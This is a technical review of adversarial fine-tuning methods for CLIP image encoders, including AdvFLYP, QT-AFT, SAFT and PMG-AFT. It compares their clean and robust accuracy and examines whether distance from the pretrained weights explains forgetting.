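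A small experiment without attacks gives some support for fine-tuning on web data. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned one ViT-B/32 on 100,000 web pairs and another on 100,000 labelled ImageNet images. Mean clean accuracy over 14 other datasets was 62.03% before fine-tuning, 62.14% after training on the web pairs and 60.46% after training on ImageNet. On Food101, accuracy fell by almost six points after ImageNet training and by less than one after web training. But the mean drop after ImageNet training was only 1.6 points, compared with 10.7 for TeCoA on the same datasets (both calculated). TeCoA trained on more images, but the gap suggests that narrow data, if it does harm, does so mainly when combined with attacks.

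### How AdvFLYP works

Xing and colleagues call their method AdvFLYP, for "adversarially finetune like you pretrain". They drew one million random image-text pairs from LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million pairs from the web. Their sample has slightly fewer images than ImageNet, which has 1.2 million.

1. Take a batch of 256 image-text pairs.
2. Run two steps of PGD on all the images together, at ε = 1/255, to raise the contrastive loss of the whole batch.
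3. Pass the attacked images through the image encoder and the texts through the frozen text encoder.
4. Compute the same loss and update the image encoder to lower it.

Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine between attacked image $i$ and text $j$, and $N$ for the batch size. The loss is the one that CLIP used in pretraining:

$$L_{\mathrm{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

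The first logarithm measures how well the model matches each image to its text, and the second measures how well it matches each text to its image. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar scores.

Suppose a batch has three pairs, with these invented cosines:

| Image | "My cat asleep on the sofa" | "Used pickup truck, one owner" | "Birthday cake shaped like a cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
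| Cat, clean | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Cat, attacked | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Truck | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Cake | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

With τ = 0.1, the clean cat photograph matches its own text with probability 0.74, and the batch loss is 0.28. The attack on the cat photograph lowers that probability to 0.33. It also makes the photograph more similar to the cake text, so the probability that this text belongs to the cake photograph falls from 0.74 to 0.57, although the cake photograph has not changed. The batch loss rises to 0.52. Because each perturbation affects the other pairs, AdvFLYP optimises the perturbations jointly, whereas TeCoA can attack each image separately. A real step would perturb all three images at once.

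### AdvFLYP against TeCoA

Xing and colleagues trained TeCoA on ImageNet and AdvFLYP on the web pairs, both with a ViT-B/32 at ε = 1/255. They tested on 14 datasets with PGD-10, AutoAttack and CW, an attack that tries to raise a wrong class's score above the correct one's. Robust accuracy here is the average over the three attacks at 1/255, in per cent:

| Dataset | Clean, TeCoA | Clean, AdvFLYP | Robust, TeCoA | Robust, AdvFLYP |
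|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 34.12 | 44.98 | 13.12 | 23.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.60 | 74.15 | 36.46 | 45.02 |
| Food101 | 55.79 | 64.72 | 26.53 | 33.98 |
| Flowers | 51.63 | 52.50 | 29.84 | 34.76 |
| Oxford Pets | 82.01 | 79.69 | 60.70 | 56.68 |
| EuroSAT | 26.97 | 23.79 | 14.10 | 5.24 |
| Mean of 14 | 51.35 | 54.27 | 33.00 | 35.61 |

Without any frozen copy, AdvFLYP leads in robust accuracy by 2.6 points on average and by 2.8 under AutoAttack alone (calculated). It still leads when the same models are tested on larger perturbations than they were trained on, with 20.07% against 17.71% at 2/255 and 5.87% against 4.09% at 4/255.

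The gains are largest on cars and food, which ImageNet's classes barely distinguish. TeCoA does better on Oxford Pets, probably because ImageNet has so many dog breeds. EuroSAT is again the exception. AdvFLYP's robust accuracy there is below the 10% expected from random guessing among its ten classes, possibly because a million random web pairs include few satellite photographs with informative texts.

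AdvFLYP recovers about 27% of the clean accuracy that TeCoA loses (our calculation). Its clean accuracy is still 7.8 points below the original CLIP's, while clean fine-tuning on web pairs caused no loss. So most of TeCoA's loss remains even when the data and objective resemble those of pretraining. The remaining loss seems to come from training on attacked images, whether through forgetting or through the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

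### Data, text or loss?

AdvFLYP changes the images, texts and loss together, so several control runs help separate their effects. The full version of AdvFLYP and some of the controls also add penalties that compare the predictions and embeddings of attacked images with the frozen copy's and with the network's own on clean images. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at 1/255, and both accuracies are means over the same 14 datasets.

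| Images | Texts | Loss | Robust (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Class names | Cross-entropy (TeCoA) | 32.17 | 51.35 |
| ImageNet | Class names | Contrastive | 31.23 | 51.66 |
| Web | Web texts | Contrastive (AdvFLYP) | 34.94 | 54.27 |
| ImageNet | Class names | Cross-entropy, with penalties | 33.88 | 54.22 |
| ImageNet | Generated captions | Contrastive, with penalties | 36.93 | Not reported |
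| Web | Web texts | Contrastive, with penalties | 37.74 | 55.84 |

The second row follows FLYP, a 2023 method for ordinary fine-tuning with the contrastive loss on labelled images. The loss alone apparently brings no benefit, but this run puts it at a disadvantage. Among 256 images from 1,000 equally common classes, about 33 pairs will share a class on average (calculated). Two images of the same class have identical texts, but the loss treats each text as wrong for the other image. A version that removed these false mismatches might do better.

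For the captioned run, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B described every ImageNet image in at most 50 words. One caption mentions a man's brown beanie and green jacket, the riverbank, and the colours of the carp he is holding. Training on these captions with the contrastive loss raised robust accuracy by 3.05 points over the class-name model with the same kinds of penalty. Switching to web data added another 0.81 points. By this calculation, captions account for almost four fifths of the robustness gain, and ImageNet's labels limit robustness much more than its images do.

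Whether web data or captioned ImageNet gives higher robust accuracy depends on the dataset, although Xing and colleagues describe the benefit of captions as limited and emphasise the advantage of web data. Web data is better on Stanford Cars (24.61% against 19.28%) and the scene dataset SUN397 (34.44% against 28.96%), while captioned ImageNet is better on Oxford Pets (64.95% against 59.88%) and STL-10. The comparison also lacks the captioned model's clean accuracy, which is the figure most relevant to forgetting. Training on web images with generated captions would show whether the advantage of web data comes from the variety of its images or is reduced by its poor texts.

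More web data helps considerably. With 100,000 pairs, the full version reached 31.79% accuracy under AutoAttack and 53.66% on clean images, making it slightly less robust than plain TeCoA on all of ImageNet. Using a million pairs raised robust accuracy by 6.0 points and clean accuracy by 2.2 (calculated). Both were still rising when Xing and colleagues stopped at a million pairs to limit training time.

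Web training also avoids specialising in ImageNet, but it lowers accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs. Full AdvFLYP scored 52.43% on these, compared with 59.75% for the original CLIP and 61.74% for PMG-AFT trained on ImageNet. On four datasets that show ImageNet classes as drawings, artworks, difficult photographs or objects in odd positions, AdvFLYP's mean lead was only 0.6 points on clean images and 1.0 under PGD-10 at 1/255 (calculated). Web data therefore helps mostly with classes that ImageNet lacks, and less with unfamiliar image styles.

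### QT-AFT: captions with FARE's loss

In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen had already kept ImageNet's images and replaced its class names with captions. Their method, QT-AFT (quality text-guided adversarial fine-tuning), adds a caption loss to FARE's embedding distance. For attacked images $z_i$ with captions $t_i$, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\|\phi(z_i)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x_i)\|_2^2 - \lambda\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z_i),\psi(t_i))/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(\phi(z_i),\psi(t_j))/\tau}}\right]$$

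with λ = 10. PGD raises both terms together, and the encoder update lowers them. The second term keeps each attacked image closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. A caption of about 50 words might mention a marmot, the rock under it and the vegetation around it, so the attack has to disturb more than the class name, and training has to protect more.

Waseda and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet for two epochs at ε = 4/255. They tested 1,000 images from each of 16 zero-shot datasets with AutoAttack's two gradient attacks at the same bound. The mean accuracies, in per cent, were:

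| Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.3 | 21.8 |
| FARE | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| FARE's loss with class names added | 49.7 | 23.3 |
| QT-AFT | 51.6 | 25.8 |

Class names added 0.9 points of robust accuracy to FARE, and replacing them with captions added another 2.5. The gain in clean accuracy over FARE is less certain, because on the full test sets QT-AFT scored 50.73% and FARE 51.10%. FARE, which uses no text, therefore already preserves most of the clean accuracy that QT-AFT retains beyond TeCoA. QT-AFT still had a clear lead under PGD-10 at 4/255, with 30.14% against 25.55%.

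With a ViT-L/14, QT-AFT leads FARE by 0.8 points (calculated) under the same AutoAttack test when PCAM is excluded, a much smaller advantage than with the ViT-B/16. With PCAM included, the mean over 12 datasets was 24.66% for QT-AFT, 25.53% for FARE and 24.95% for TeCoA. PCAM distorts these averages, as it did in FARE's original tests, because FARE scored 48.0% on it with and without the attack. Clean accuracy was 57.18% with QT-AFT and 54.54% with FARE.

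Waseda and colleagues tested which words matter by removing some from the captions and retraining. Mean robust accuracy fell from 25.8% to 24.3% without adjectives and adverbs, 24.9% without function words such as "on" and "under", and 23.2% without nouns. They conclude that descriptive words contribute to robustness. However, captions reduced to nouns alone still gave 25.6%. If adjectives, adverbs and function words mattered as much as the separate runs suggest, removing them all should have lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 points. Random variation between runs could explain many of these differences. On a texture dataset, whose labels are adjectives such as "striped", removing the nouns raised robust accuracy from 14.6% to 20.8%, which is consistent with the idea that the useful words depend on the task.

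Writing the captions takes more compute than the fine-tuning. Waseda and colleagues used the vision-language model InternVL-2.5-8B, which took about ten days on two A100 GPUs, while fine-tuning the ViT-B/16 took about ten hours on one. Captions from the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B took three days on one GPU and worked almost as well, with 25.5% robust and 52.3% clean accuracy. Other researchers can reuse a finished set of captions.

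### SAFT: several descriptions of each class

Describing each class once takes less work than describing every image. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* takes this approach in a method called SAFT, motivated by a weakness in TeCoA's attacks. On six ImageNet animal classes, attacks aimed at a template such as "A photo of a dog" always lowered the image's similarity to that template, but lowered its similarity to richer descriptions of the class only 64.8% of the time. Training on such attacks may therefore protect the image's match to the template's wording more than its match to the concept.

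SAFT prompts a language model to describe what each class looks like. It ranks the descriptions by the cosine similarity of their text embeddings to that of the class name and keeps the top five, which should remove false ones. During training, PGD lowers the attacked image's average similarity to all five, and the encoder is trained to restore it. The experiments combine these descriptions with TGA-ZSR's loss, so SAFT also uses attention maps from a frozen copy of the encoder.

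The following results are means over 15 zero-shot datasets, in per cent, for a ViT-B/32 trained and tested at ε = 1/255:

| Fine-tuning data | Measure | TeCoA | TGA-ZSR | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | Clean | 43.08 | 54.58 | 55.27 |
| TinyImageNet | Robust, PGD-100 | 26.00 | 31.50 | 35.35 |
| TinyImageNet | Robust, AutoAttack | 23.64 | 28.89 | 30.06 |
| ImageNet | Clean | 53.58 | 62.43 | 63.14 |
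| ImageNet | Robust, PGD-100 | 31.29 | 28.95 | 30.82 |

SAFT is best compared with TGA-ZSR, to which it adds only the descriptions and the new attack. These raise clean accuracy by 0.7 points on either dataset (calculated). They raise robust accuracy by 3.85 points under PGD-100 after training on TinyImageNet, but by only 1.17 points under AutoAttack. After one epoch on ImageNet, SAFT is no more robust than TeCoA. Its clean accuracy is much higher, but most of that gain comes from TGA-ZSR's loss.

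SAFT is also sensitive to the number of descriptions. Averaged over TinyImageNet and three zero-shot datasets, robust accuracy under PGD-100 was 50.26% with one description, 43.87% with three, 53.21% with five and 48.62% with six. TGA-ZSR averages 47.06% on the same four datasets (calculated), and SAFT falls below that for five of the ten settings, which range from one to ten descriptions. If richer text were the main cause of the improvement, accuracy should not vary so erratically. The main experiments use five descriptions because that setting did best on these test datasets, so their results probably overstate the gain a user would get without tuning the number.

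*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) enriches ImageNet's labels with superclasses from the dataset's hierarchy, up to five levels deep, instead of generated text, so that training also covers broader categories. It reports a mean gain of 6.4% in robustness over FARE at ε = 1/255.

### Obstacles to continuing pretraining

Nobody outside OpenAI can continue CLIP's pretraining on the original data, because OpenAI has not released it. LAION-400M is a substitute, but its creators used CLIP to filter it, so it contains image-text pairs that CLIP already scored as well matched. Training on these pairs may help preserve CLIP's abilities regardless of how closely they resemble the original data. Xing and colleagues could use only pairs whose web addresses still worked, so another group sampling later would get a somewhat different dataset.

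Fine-tuning on web data also makes the "zero-shot" evaluation less strict. A million random image-text pairs probably include cars for sale with the make and model in the text. AdvFLYP's gain of more than ten points on Stanford Cars may partly reflect training on attacked photographs of cars paired with such text, which TeCoA's labels did not provide. This is an advantage for someone who wants a robust general model, but it makes the gain weaker evidence that the method preserves knowledge absent from the fine-tuning data.

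Many web texts describe their images badly. When a photograph's text is just a shop's name, the contrastive loss has little to do with what the photograph shows, and an attack that raises this loss may distort the embedding in unhelpful ways. Xing and colleagues added their penalties for this reason. The penalties raised mean robust accuracy over the three attacks from 35.61% to 38.39%, about as much as the gain from TeCoA to plain AdvFLYP. Without them, AdvFLYP's clean accuracy on ImageNet (54.27%) is almost the same as PMG-AFT's (54.25%), so comparing predictions with a frozen copy preserved as much clean accuracy as changing the data and objective did. Combining the two approaches gave the best results.

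Copying pretraining more closely does not always help. CLIP trained both encoders, but when Xing and colleagues unfroze the text encoder in full AdvFLYP, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 37.74% to 33.89% and clean accuracy fell by two points. CLIP's pretraining used batches of around 32,000 pairs. In AdvFLYP, batches smaller than 256 worked poorly, but raising the size to 512 or 1,024 increased clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. Xing and colleagues suggest that joint perturbations are harder to optimise over a larger batch, which weakens the attacks.

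*Double Visual Defense* (2025) avoids the separate repair stage by building adversarial training into CLIP's contrastive pretraining and then into LLaVA's instruction tuning. The model can then acquire knowledge and robustness together, but only groups that can run adversarial training at pretraining scale can use this approach.

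## Does distance from the pretrained weights cause the overfitting?

Wang and colleagues attribute forgetting to how far adversarial fine-tuning moves CLIP's weights from their pretrained values. Liu and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. Their method, TWINS, trains a robust network using normalisation statistics from both pretraining and fine-tuning. The weights move away from their starting values faster than in plain adversarial training, yet the network overfits less.

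### What the two groups measured

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet and plotted the relative $\ell_2$ distance from the original CLIP weights during training. Relative distance normally means the length of the change divided by the length of the original weight vector. The distance grew with both ordinary fine-tuning and TeCoA, but more with TeCoA.

TeCoA's weights moved further than those of the ordinarily fine-tuned model, and it also lost more clean accuracy on average, but not on every dataset. On Stanford Cars, accuracy fell from 55.27% to 37.89% with TeCoA and to 37.10% with ordinary fine-tuning. On the scene dataset SUN397, TeCoA scored 47.01% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 46.61%. Forgetting can also happen without any change to the encoder's weights. Wang and colleagues' prompt-tuning runs left them all unchanged but lost more clean accuracy than full fine-tuning.

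The weights may move farther simply because the task is harder. A network under attack keeps making mistakes, so its loss and gradients stay large, and each training step continues to move the weights. Training on attacked images could then cause both the distance and the forgetting, without one causing the other.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned an already robust ResNet-50 for 60 epochs at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256, and plotted how far the weights moved from their starting values. On all three datasets, the weights moved away much faster with TWINS than with plain adversarial training. TWINS also reduced robust overfitting. The late drop in PGD-10 accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 0.52 points with TWINS and 2.86 with plain adversarial training. On Caltech-256 the drops were 0.40 and 0.73 points.

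Part of the difference in speed may come from the training settings. On CIFAR-10, the selected learning rate was three times as high for TWINS (0.003 against 0.001), but the rates were equal on the other two datasets. TWINS also adds a second loss with weight λ. If it averages each loss over its half of the batch, as the published formula for its TRADES version does, the total loss is about 1 + λ times as large as in plain adversarial training. With the selected weights, that would roughly double the gradients on CIFAR-10 and increase them by 30% to 40% on the other datasets (calculated), apart from any benefit from the old statistics.

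### Why both results can be true

The two results would conflict only if distance affected every kind of overfitting the same way. Wang and colleagues started from an ordinary CLIP model and measured forgetting on other datasets. Liu and colleagues started from a robust network and measured the late decline in robust accuracy on the fine-tuning data. TWINS may have forgotten more of ImageNet than plain adversarial training did, but Liu and colleagues' tests would not have detected it.

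CLIP and the ResNet-50 also differ in how useful their starting weights are. The original CLIP can already classify the test datasets, so any change to its weights risks damaging an ability that the tests measure. The ResNet-50 has a new classification layer and must learn new classes, so its weights have to change. Liu and colleagues call its starting point suboptimal and think leaving it quickly helps the network find a better solution.

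However, the TWINS paper attributes the reduction in robust overfitting to steadier gradients, not to distance from the pretrained weights. The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation poorly, because TWINS reduced the late drop in robust accuracy there by 1.6 points (calculated) even though the gradients were not clearly steadier.

Liu and colleagues' result therefore shows that moving further from the pretrained weights does not always mean more overfitting of every kind. It does not show whether distance causes CLIP to forget.

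### A large move that changes nothing

Batch normalisation makes weight distance especially hard to interpret. Suppose a unit has weights (3, 4) and receives the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) from three images. Its outputs are 3, 4 and 7, and the next layer subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. This table compares doubling the weights with swapping them:

| Weights | Distance from (3, 4) | Outputs | After normalisation |
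|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0 | 3, 4, 7 | −0.98, −0.39, 1.37 |
| (6, 8) | 5 | 6, 8, 14 | −0.98, −0.39, 1.37 |
| (4, 3) | 1.41 | 4, 3, 7 | −0.39, −0.98, 1.37 |

Doubling the weights moves them by a distance equal to their original length but doesn't change what later layers receive. Swapping the weights moves them much less but reverses the order of the first two images. At test time the layer uses stored averages, which also double once training has updated them.

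Weight decay causes such rescaling in real training. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Liu and colleagues, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by about 12% with plain adversarial training and 31% with TWINS, given their learning rates and assuming the common momentum value of 0.9. The true shrinkage will differ because the gradients also change the length of the weights and, in TWINS, the loss computed with fixed statistics resists rescaling. Still, a noticeable part of the measured distance on CIFAR-10 could be movement that doesn't affect the model's answers. On CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256, both methods used the same learning rate and weight decay, so weight decay alone would not explain why TWINS moved faster.

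CLIP's ViT-B/32 has no batch normalisation, but its weights can also change without affecting its outputs. Each attention layer computes vectors called queries and keys and uses only their dot products. Doubling the weights and biases that produce the queries and halving those that produce the keys leaves every dot product the same. Nothing suggests that this accounts for much of the distance Wang and colleagues measured, but such changes add to the distance just as harmful ones do.

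### A theoretical case for staying close

Li and Zhang (2021), in *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks*, give a mathematical reason to limit distance. They study fine-tuning in which layer $i$ may move at most $D_i$ from its pretrained weights:

$$\min_W L_{\mathrm{train}}(W) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|W_i - W_i^{\mathrm{pre}}\|_F \le D_i \ \text{ for every layer } i$$

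The subscript $F$ means the ordinary Euclidean length when one treats the matrix as a long vector. For a network with $m$ layers and $n$ training examples, they prove that with probability at least $1-2p$,

$$L_{\mathrm{test}} \le L_{\mathrm{train}} + \kappa + C_2\sqrt{\frac{\frac{36}{\kappa^2}\,C_1^2 H \log(4mHC_2)\; S^2 \sum_i D_i^2 + 3\ln\frac{n}{p} + 8}{n}}$$

$$\text{with}\quad S = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j\neq i}(B_j + D_j)$$

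Here $B_i$ limits how much pretrained layer $i$ can stretch a vector, $C_1$ limits the length of the inputs, $C_2$ is the largest possible loss, $H$ is the largest layer or input dimension, and κ is a small margin that one can choose.

The proof adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to both the pretrained and the fine-tuned weights. The KL divergence between the two distributions is the squared distance between the original sets of weights, divided by 2σ². A theorem from PAC-Bayes theory then bounds the gap between training and test loss, averaged over the noise, in terms of this divergence. More noise makes the divergence smaller but disturbs the network's outputs more. $S$ measures how strongly the layers can amplify that disturbance.

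The theorem assumes a feedforward network and a loss that changes no faster than the network's output. Li and Zhang say it can be extended to convolutional networks. It also assumes that the pretrained weights don't depend on the fine-tuning data, which is false when an ImageNet model is fine-tuned on Stanford Dogs, whose photographs come from ImageNet. Training and test examples must come from the same distribution, so the bound applies to overfitting on the fine-tuning task and gives no guarantee about forgetting other datasets.

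The theorem also covers only the ordinary loss. Li and Zhang leave adversarial training in fine-tuning to future work, but their argument seems to extend to it. They bound the effect of noise on the output for every permitted input, so the same bound should hold for the worst input near each image if $C_1$ is large enough to include the attacked images. The extended theorem would concern the true worst-case loss, which PGD may underestimate on the training images, so a low measured training loss would not show that the true one is low.

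The numerical guarantee is weak even for a tiny network. Suppose the network has two layers with $B_i = 2$ and $D_i = 0.5$, dimensions of at most 100, and inputs and losses no greater than 1. With 1.2 million training images, as many as ImageNet has, and the best choice of κ, the bound on the gap is about 1.4 (calculated), but the gap can't exceed 1 when losses are between 0 and 1. The theorem is therefore useful only as a hint about what to constrain.

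When Li and Zhang fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, the upper layers moved much further than the lower ones, relative to their original size. They therefore limited layer $i$'s distance from its pretrained weights to $D_i = D\gamma^{i-1}$, with γ > 1 so that upper layers can move further. After each training step, their method moves any layer that has exceeded its limit back to that limit.

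With a ResNet-101, the full method averaged 84.9% clean accuracy over seven datasets, compared with 83.6% for equal limits on all layers, 84.1% for L2-SP and 81.9% for fine-tuning with early stopping alone (calculated averages). The full method also corrects doubtful labels or gives them less weight, which may explain some of the gain. Each network was tested on the dataset it had just been fine-tuned on, without attacks.

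Li and Zhang point out that layer-wise limits also reduce $\sum_i D_i^2$, the distance term in the bound. This holds on six of the seven datasets. The exception is Stanford Cars, where the layer-wise limits allowed more movement than the equal ones (4,150 against 2,480) and accuracy was about the same. Fine-tuning with early stopping alone did slightly better there than either.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

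To test whether weight distance causes forgetting, one would have to vary it separately from the change in the network's outputs. Start every run from the same CLIP, use the same fine-tuning data, attack and ε, and make two comparisons:

| Held equal | Made to differ | If weight distance matters | If output distance matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight distance | Output distance | Similar forgetting | More forgetting when outputs move further |
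| Output distance | Weight distance | More forgetting when weights move further | Similar forgetting |

Training different layers, or adding a penalty on outputs, could produce models at the same weight distance with different outputs. Tuning an output penalty, with and without an additional weight penalty, could produce models whose outputs have moved equally far but whose weight distances differ. One would then measure every model's clean and robust accuracy on the same unseen datasets. The runs should also reach similar robustness on the fine-tuning data, because a model that has gained little robustness may have forgotten little for that reason alone.

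Output distance should be measured on a varied collection of photographs from outside the test datasets, to test whether it predicts forgetting on images that were not used to measure it. If two models give identical outputs on the test images, their accuracies on those images are identical by definition.

### Partial tests without attacks

Nobody appears to have run this experiment with adversarial fine-tuning. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* comes closest, with ordinary fine-tuning. It compares 48 ViT-B/32 models trained on EuroSAT or Oxford Pets, and measures forgetting by how much of CLIP's original CIFAR-100 accuracy each model retains. The rank correlation with retention was −0.84 for relative weight change, −0.92 for the change in output embeddings, and 0.96 for CKA, which measures how similar two networks' internal representations are. The correlations for weight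 change and output embeddings were slightly stronger on two further fine-tuning datasets. The confidence intervals are too wide to establish that CKA is a better predictor than weight change.

In one pair of EuroSAT runs, training only the last block of the encoder at a high learning rate changed the weights more than training the whole encoder at a lower rate. Yet the model with the larger weight change retained 83.8% of its CIFAR-100 accuracy, while the other retained 22.3%. It evidently matters which weights change, and total distance doesn't measure that. Choosing the model with the smallest weight change can therefore be a mistake. Among similarly accurate models trained on a texture dataset, the one with the smallest change retained only 23.0%, although another retained 86.2%.

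Interpolating halfway back to the original weights raised retention from 43.9% to 90.8% in the same work. This halves the weight distance, but it also brings the outputs closer to the original model's, so the result does not show which of the two changes accounts for the improvement.

*Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023) separates weight distance from feature change somewhat better by comparing L2-SP with LDIFS, a penalty on changes in features. L2-SP kept the weights closer to the original model, while LDIFS kept the features closer. When LDIFS was applied only to EuroSAT images, it also limited feature changes on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs. The paper reports that LDIFS significantly reduces forgetting, so a model can forget less without staying as close to its original weights as it does under L2-SP.

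Research on reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning also casts doubt on weight distance as an explanation for forgetting, but does not establish a reliable alternative. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that some models forgot little despite large weight changes, while others forgot after small ones. Changes in internal activations predicted forgetting no better than the best weight measures. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on the new task. In language models, however, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and losses on other tasks, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

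For adversarial fine-tuning, the closest evidence comes from a comparison of learning rates. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE on a ViT-B encoder, lowering the rate from 0.0001 to 0.00001 raised clean zero-shot accuracy by 4.2 points. Zero-shot robustness stayed similar, but robustness on ImageNet fell by about 5 points. Smaller steps would normally keep both the weights and the outputs closer to the original, so this result fits either explanation.

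## Predictions or embeddings, clean or attacked images: what should be held fixed?

If forgetting depends more on how far a network's outputs move than on how far its weights do, the next decision is which outputs to preserve. Methods that use a frozen copy compare either class probabilities or embeddings, and they give the frozen copy either the clean image or the attacked one. These two choices are rarely tested separately.

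| | Frozen copy gets the clean image | Frozen copy gets the attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | TIMA, CAPT | PMG-AFT, AdvFLYP's output penalty |
| Embeddings or similar features | FARE, LORE, ARREST, QT-AFT | AdvFLYP's feature penalty |

FARE and PMG-AFT differ in both choices, so comparing their results cannot show which choice matters. They also train against different attacks. FARE's attack pushes the embedding away from its target, while PMG-AFT's attack raises the classification loss.

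### What each comparison protects

Matching embeddings also matches predictions. If two embeddings of length one are a distance $d$ apart, their cosines with any text differ by at most $d$. When the class probabilities come from a softmax over the plain cosines, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) then gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \frac{d^2}{2}$$

for any list of classes.

Two images can have identical predictions but different embeddings. Suppose embeddings have three dimensions, and the text embeddings for cat, dog and truck are (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The image embeddings (0.9, 0.26, 0.35) and (0.9, 0.26, −0.35) have the same cosine with each of these, so the divergence between their predictions is zero. But the image embeddings are 0.7 apart, and a new class with the text embedding (0, 0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.42 with the first and about zero with the second.

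A ViT-B/32 embedding has 512 dimensions, so TinyImageNet's 200 class texts leave at least 312 directions unconstrained. ImageNet's 1,000 class texts could in principle constrain all 512, and so could the new web texts in each AdvFLYP batch, but many directions would still have little effect on the predictions.

That freedom is a risk for classes outside the list, but it may also help robustness. Some directions in the original embedding may be easy to attack, and a network that only has to match predictions can change them. The mathematics therefore doesn't show which comparison is better for robustness.

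### When an attack fools the frozen copy

Suppose the frozen copy gives a clean photograph of a cat the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for cat, dog and truck, and gives the attacked version (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The network being trained gives the attacked version (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which is correct and close to the original model's clean prediction. With the trained network's probabilities first, as in PMG-AFT, the divergence is

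$$0.6\log\tfrac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.3\log\tfrac{0.3}{0.2} + 0.1\log\tfrac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.03$$

from the clean reference and

$$0.6\log\tfrac{0.6}{0.2} + 0.3\log\tfrac{0.3}{0.7} + 0.1\log\tfrac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.40$$

from the attacked one. The attacked reference penalises the network heavily for resisting the attack.

The cross-entropy loss counters this by raising the probability of the correct label, "cat". When it is added to the divergence with equal weight, the total is lowest at about (0.88, 0.08, 0.04) with the clean reference and (0.58, 0.37, 0.05) with the attacked one (calculated). Both answers are "cat", but the attacked reference leaves a much smaller margin, and a slightly stronger attack could change the answer.

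PMG-AFT's frozen-copy term is already at its minimum for the original, vulnerable network, so only the other terms train the network to be robust. FARE's loss starts large because the attacked embedding is far from the clean target, and reducing this loss directly improves robustness. However, the large initial loss also causes the early damage that Khodabandeh and colleagues observed.

How misleading the attacked reference is later in training depends on whether attacks made for the trained network still fool the original. Schlarmann and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction. They attacked COCO images at ε = 4/255 to fool LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder, which cut its caption score to 3.1. On the same images, LLaVA scored 115.5 with a FARE encoder and 105.7 with a TeCoA encoder, both fine-tuned at 2/255, so attacks made for the original encoder barely affected the fine-tuned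 ones.

The reverse need not hold, because the original encoder is much easier to fool. One could test this directly by recording how often the frozen copy's top class changes when the attacked training image replaces the clean one. If it rarely changes after the first few hundred updates, the choice between the two images matters little for most of training. If changes remain common, the clean image should be the better reference.

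Xing and colleagues measured how far attacks turn CLIP's embeddings, which indicates how wrong the reference could be at the start. On 256 ImageNet images, attacks turned the original CLIP's embeddings by an average of 0.586 radians, or about 34 degrees. The angle was about 7 degrees after AdvFLYP training, and just under 6 with the penalties.

### Two ablations that disagree

Wang and colleagues tested PMG-AFT with different layers and distance measures. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet and tested it on 16 datasets with PGD-10 at ε = 1/255. "Features" in this table are the outputs of the layer before the class probabilities. TeCoA, tested in the same set-up, has no penalty.

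| Compared | Distance | Mean clean (%) | Mean robust (%) | Robust on TinyImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (TeCoA) | None | 46.99 | 26.96 | 19.33 |
| Probabilities | KL divergence | 55.71 | 31.95 | 14.84 |
| Probabilities | Euclidean ($\ell_2$) | 48.21 | 27.23 | 19.53 |
| Features | Euclidean ($\ell_2$) | 38.32 | 22.90 | 28.12 |
| Features | Cosine | 52.98 | 24.53 | 10.15 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty works better closer to the output, and that KL divergence is the best measure there. Matching features by Euclidean distance gave lower clean and robust accuracy than TeCoA.

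Xing and colleagues reached a different conclusion with AdvFLYP. Their output penalty uses the KL divergence between probabilities, and their feature penalty uses the distance between embeddings scaled to length one. They tested each penalty on a ViT-B/32 trained on a million web pairs, then repeated the test with TeCoA on ImageNet. These are means over 14 datasets, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 1/255:

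| Penalty | Web, clean (%) | Web, robust (%) | ImageNet, clean (%) | ImageNet, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.27 | 34.94 | 51.35 | 32.17 |
| Output | 53.86 | 37.40 | 54.25 | 33.89 |
| Feature | 57.50 | 35.01 | 52.31 | 32.94 |
| Both | 55.84 | 37.74 | 54.22 | 33.88 |

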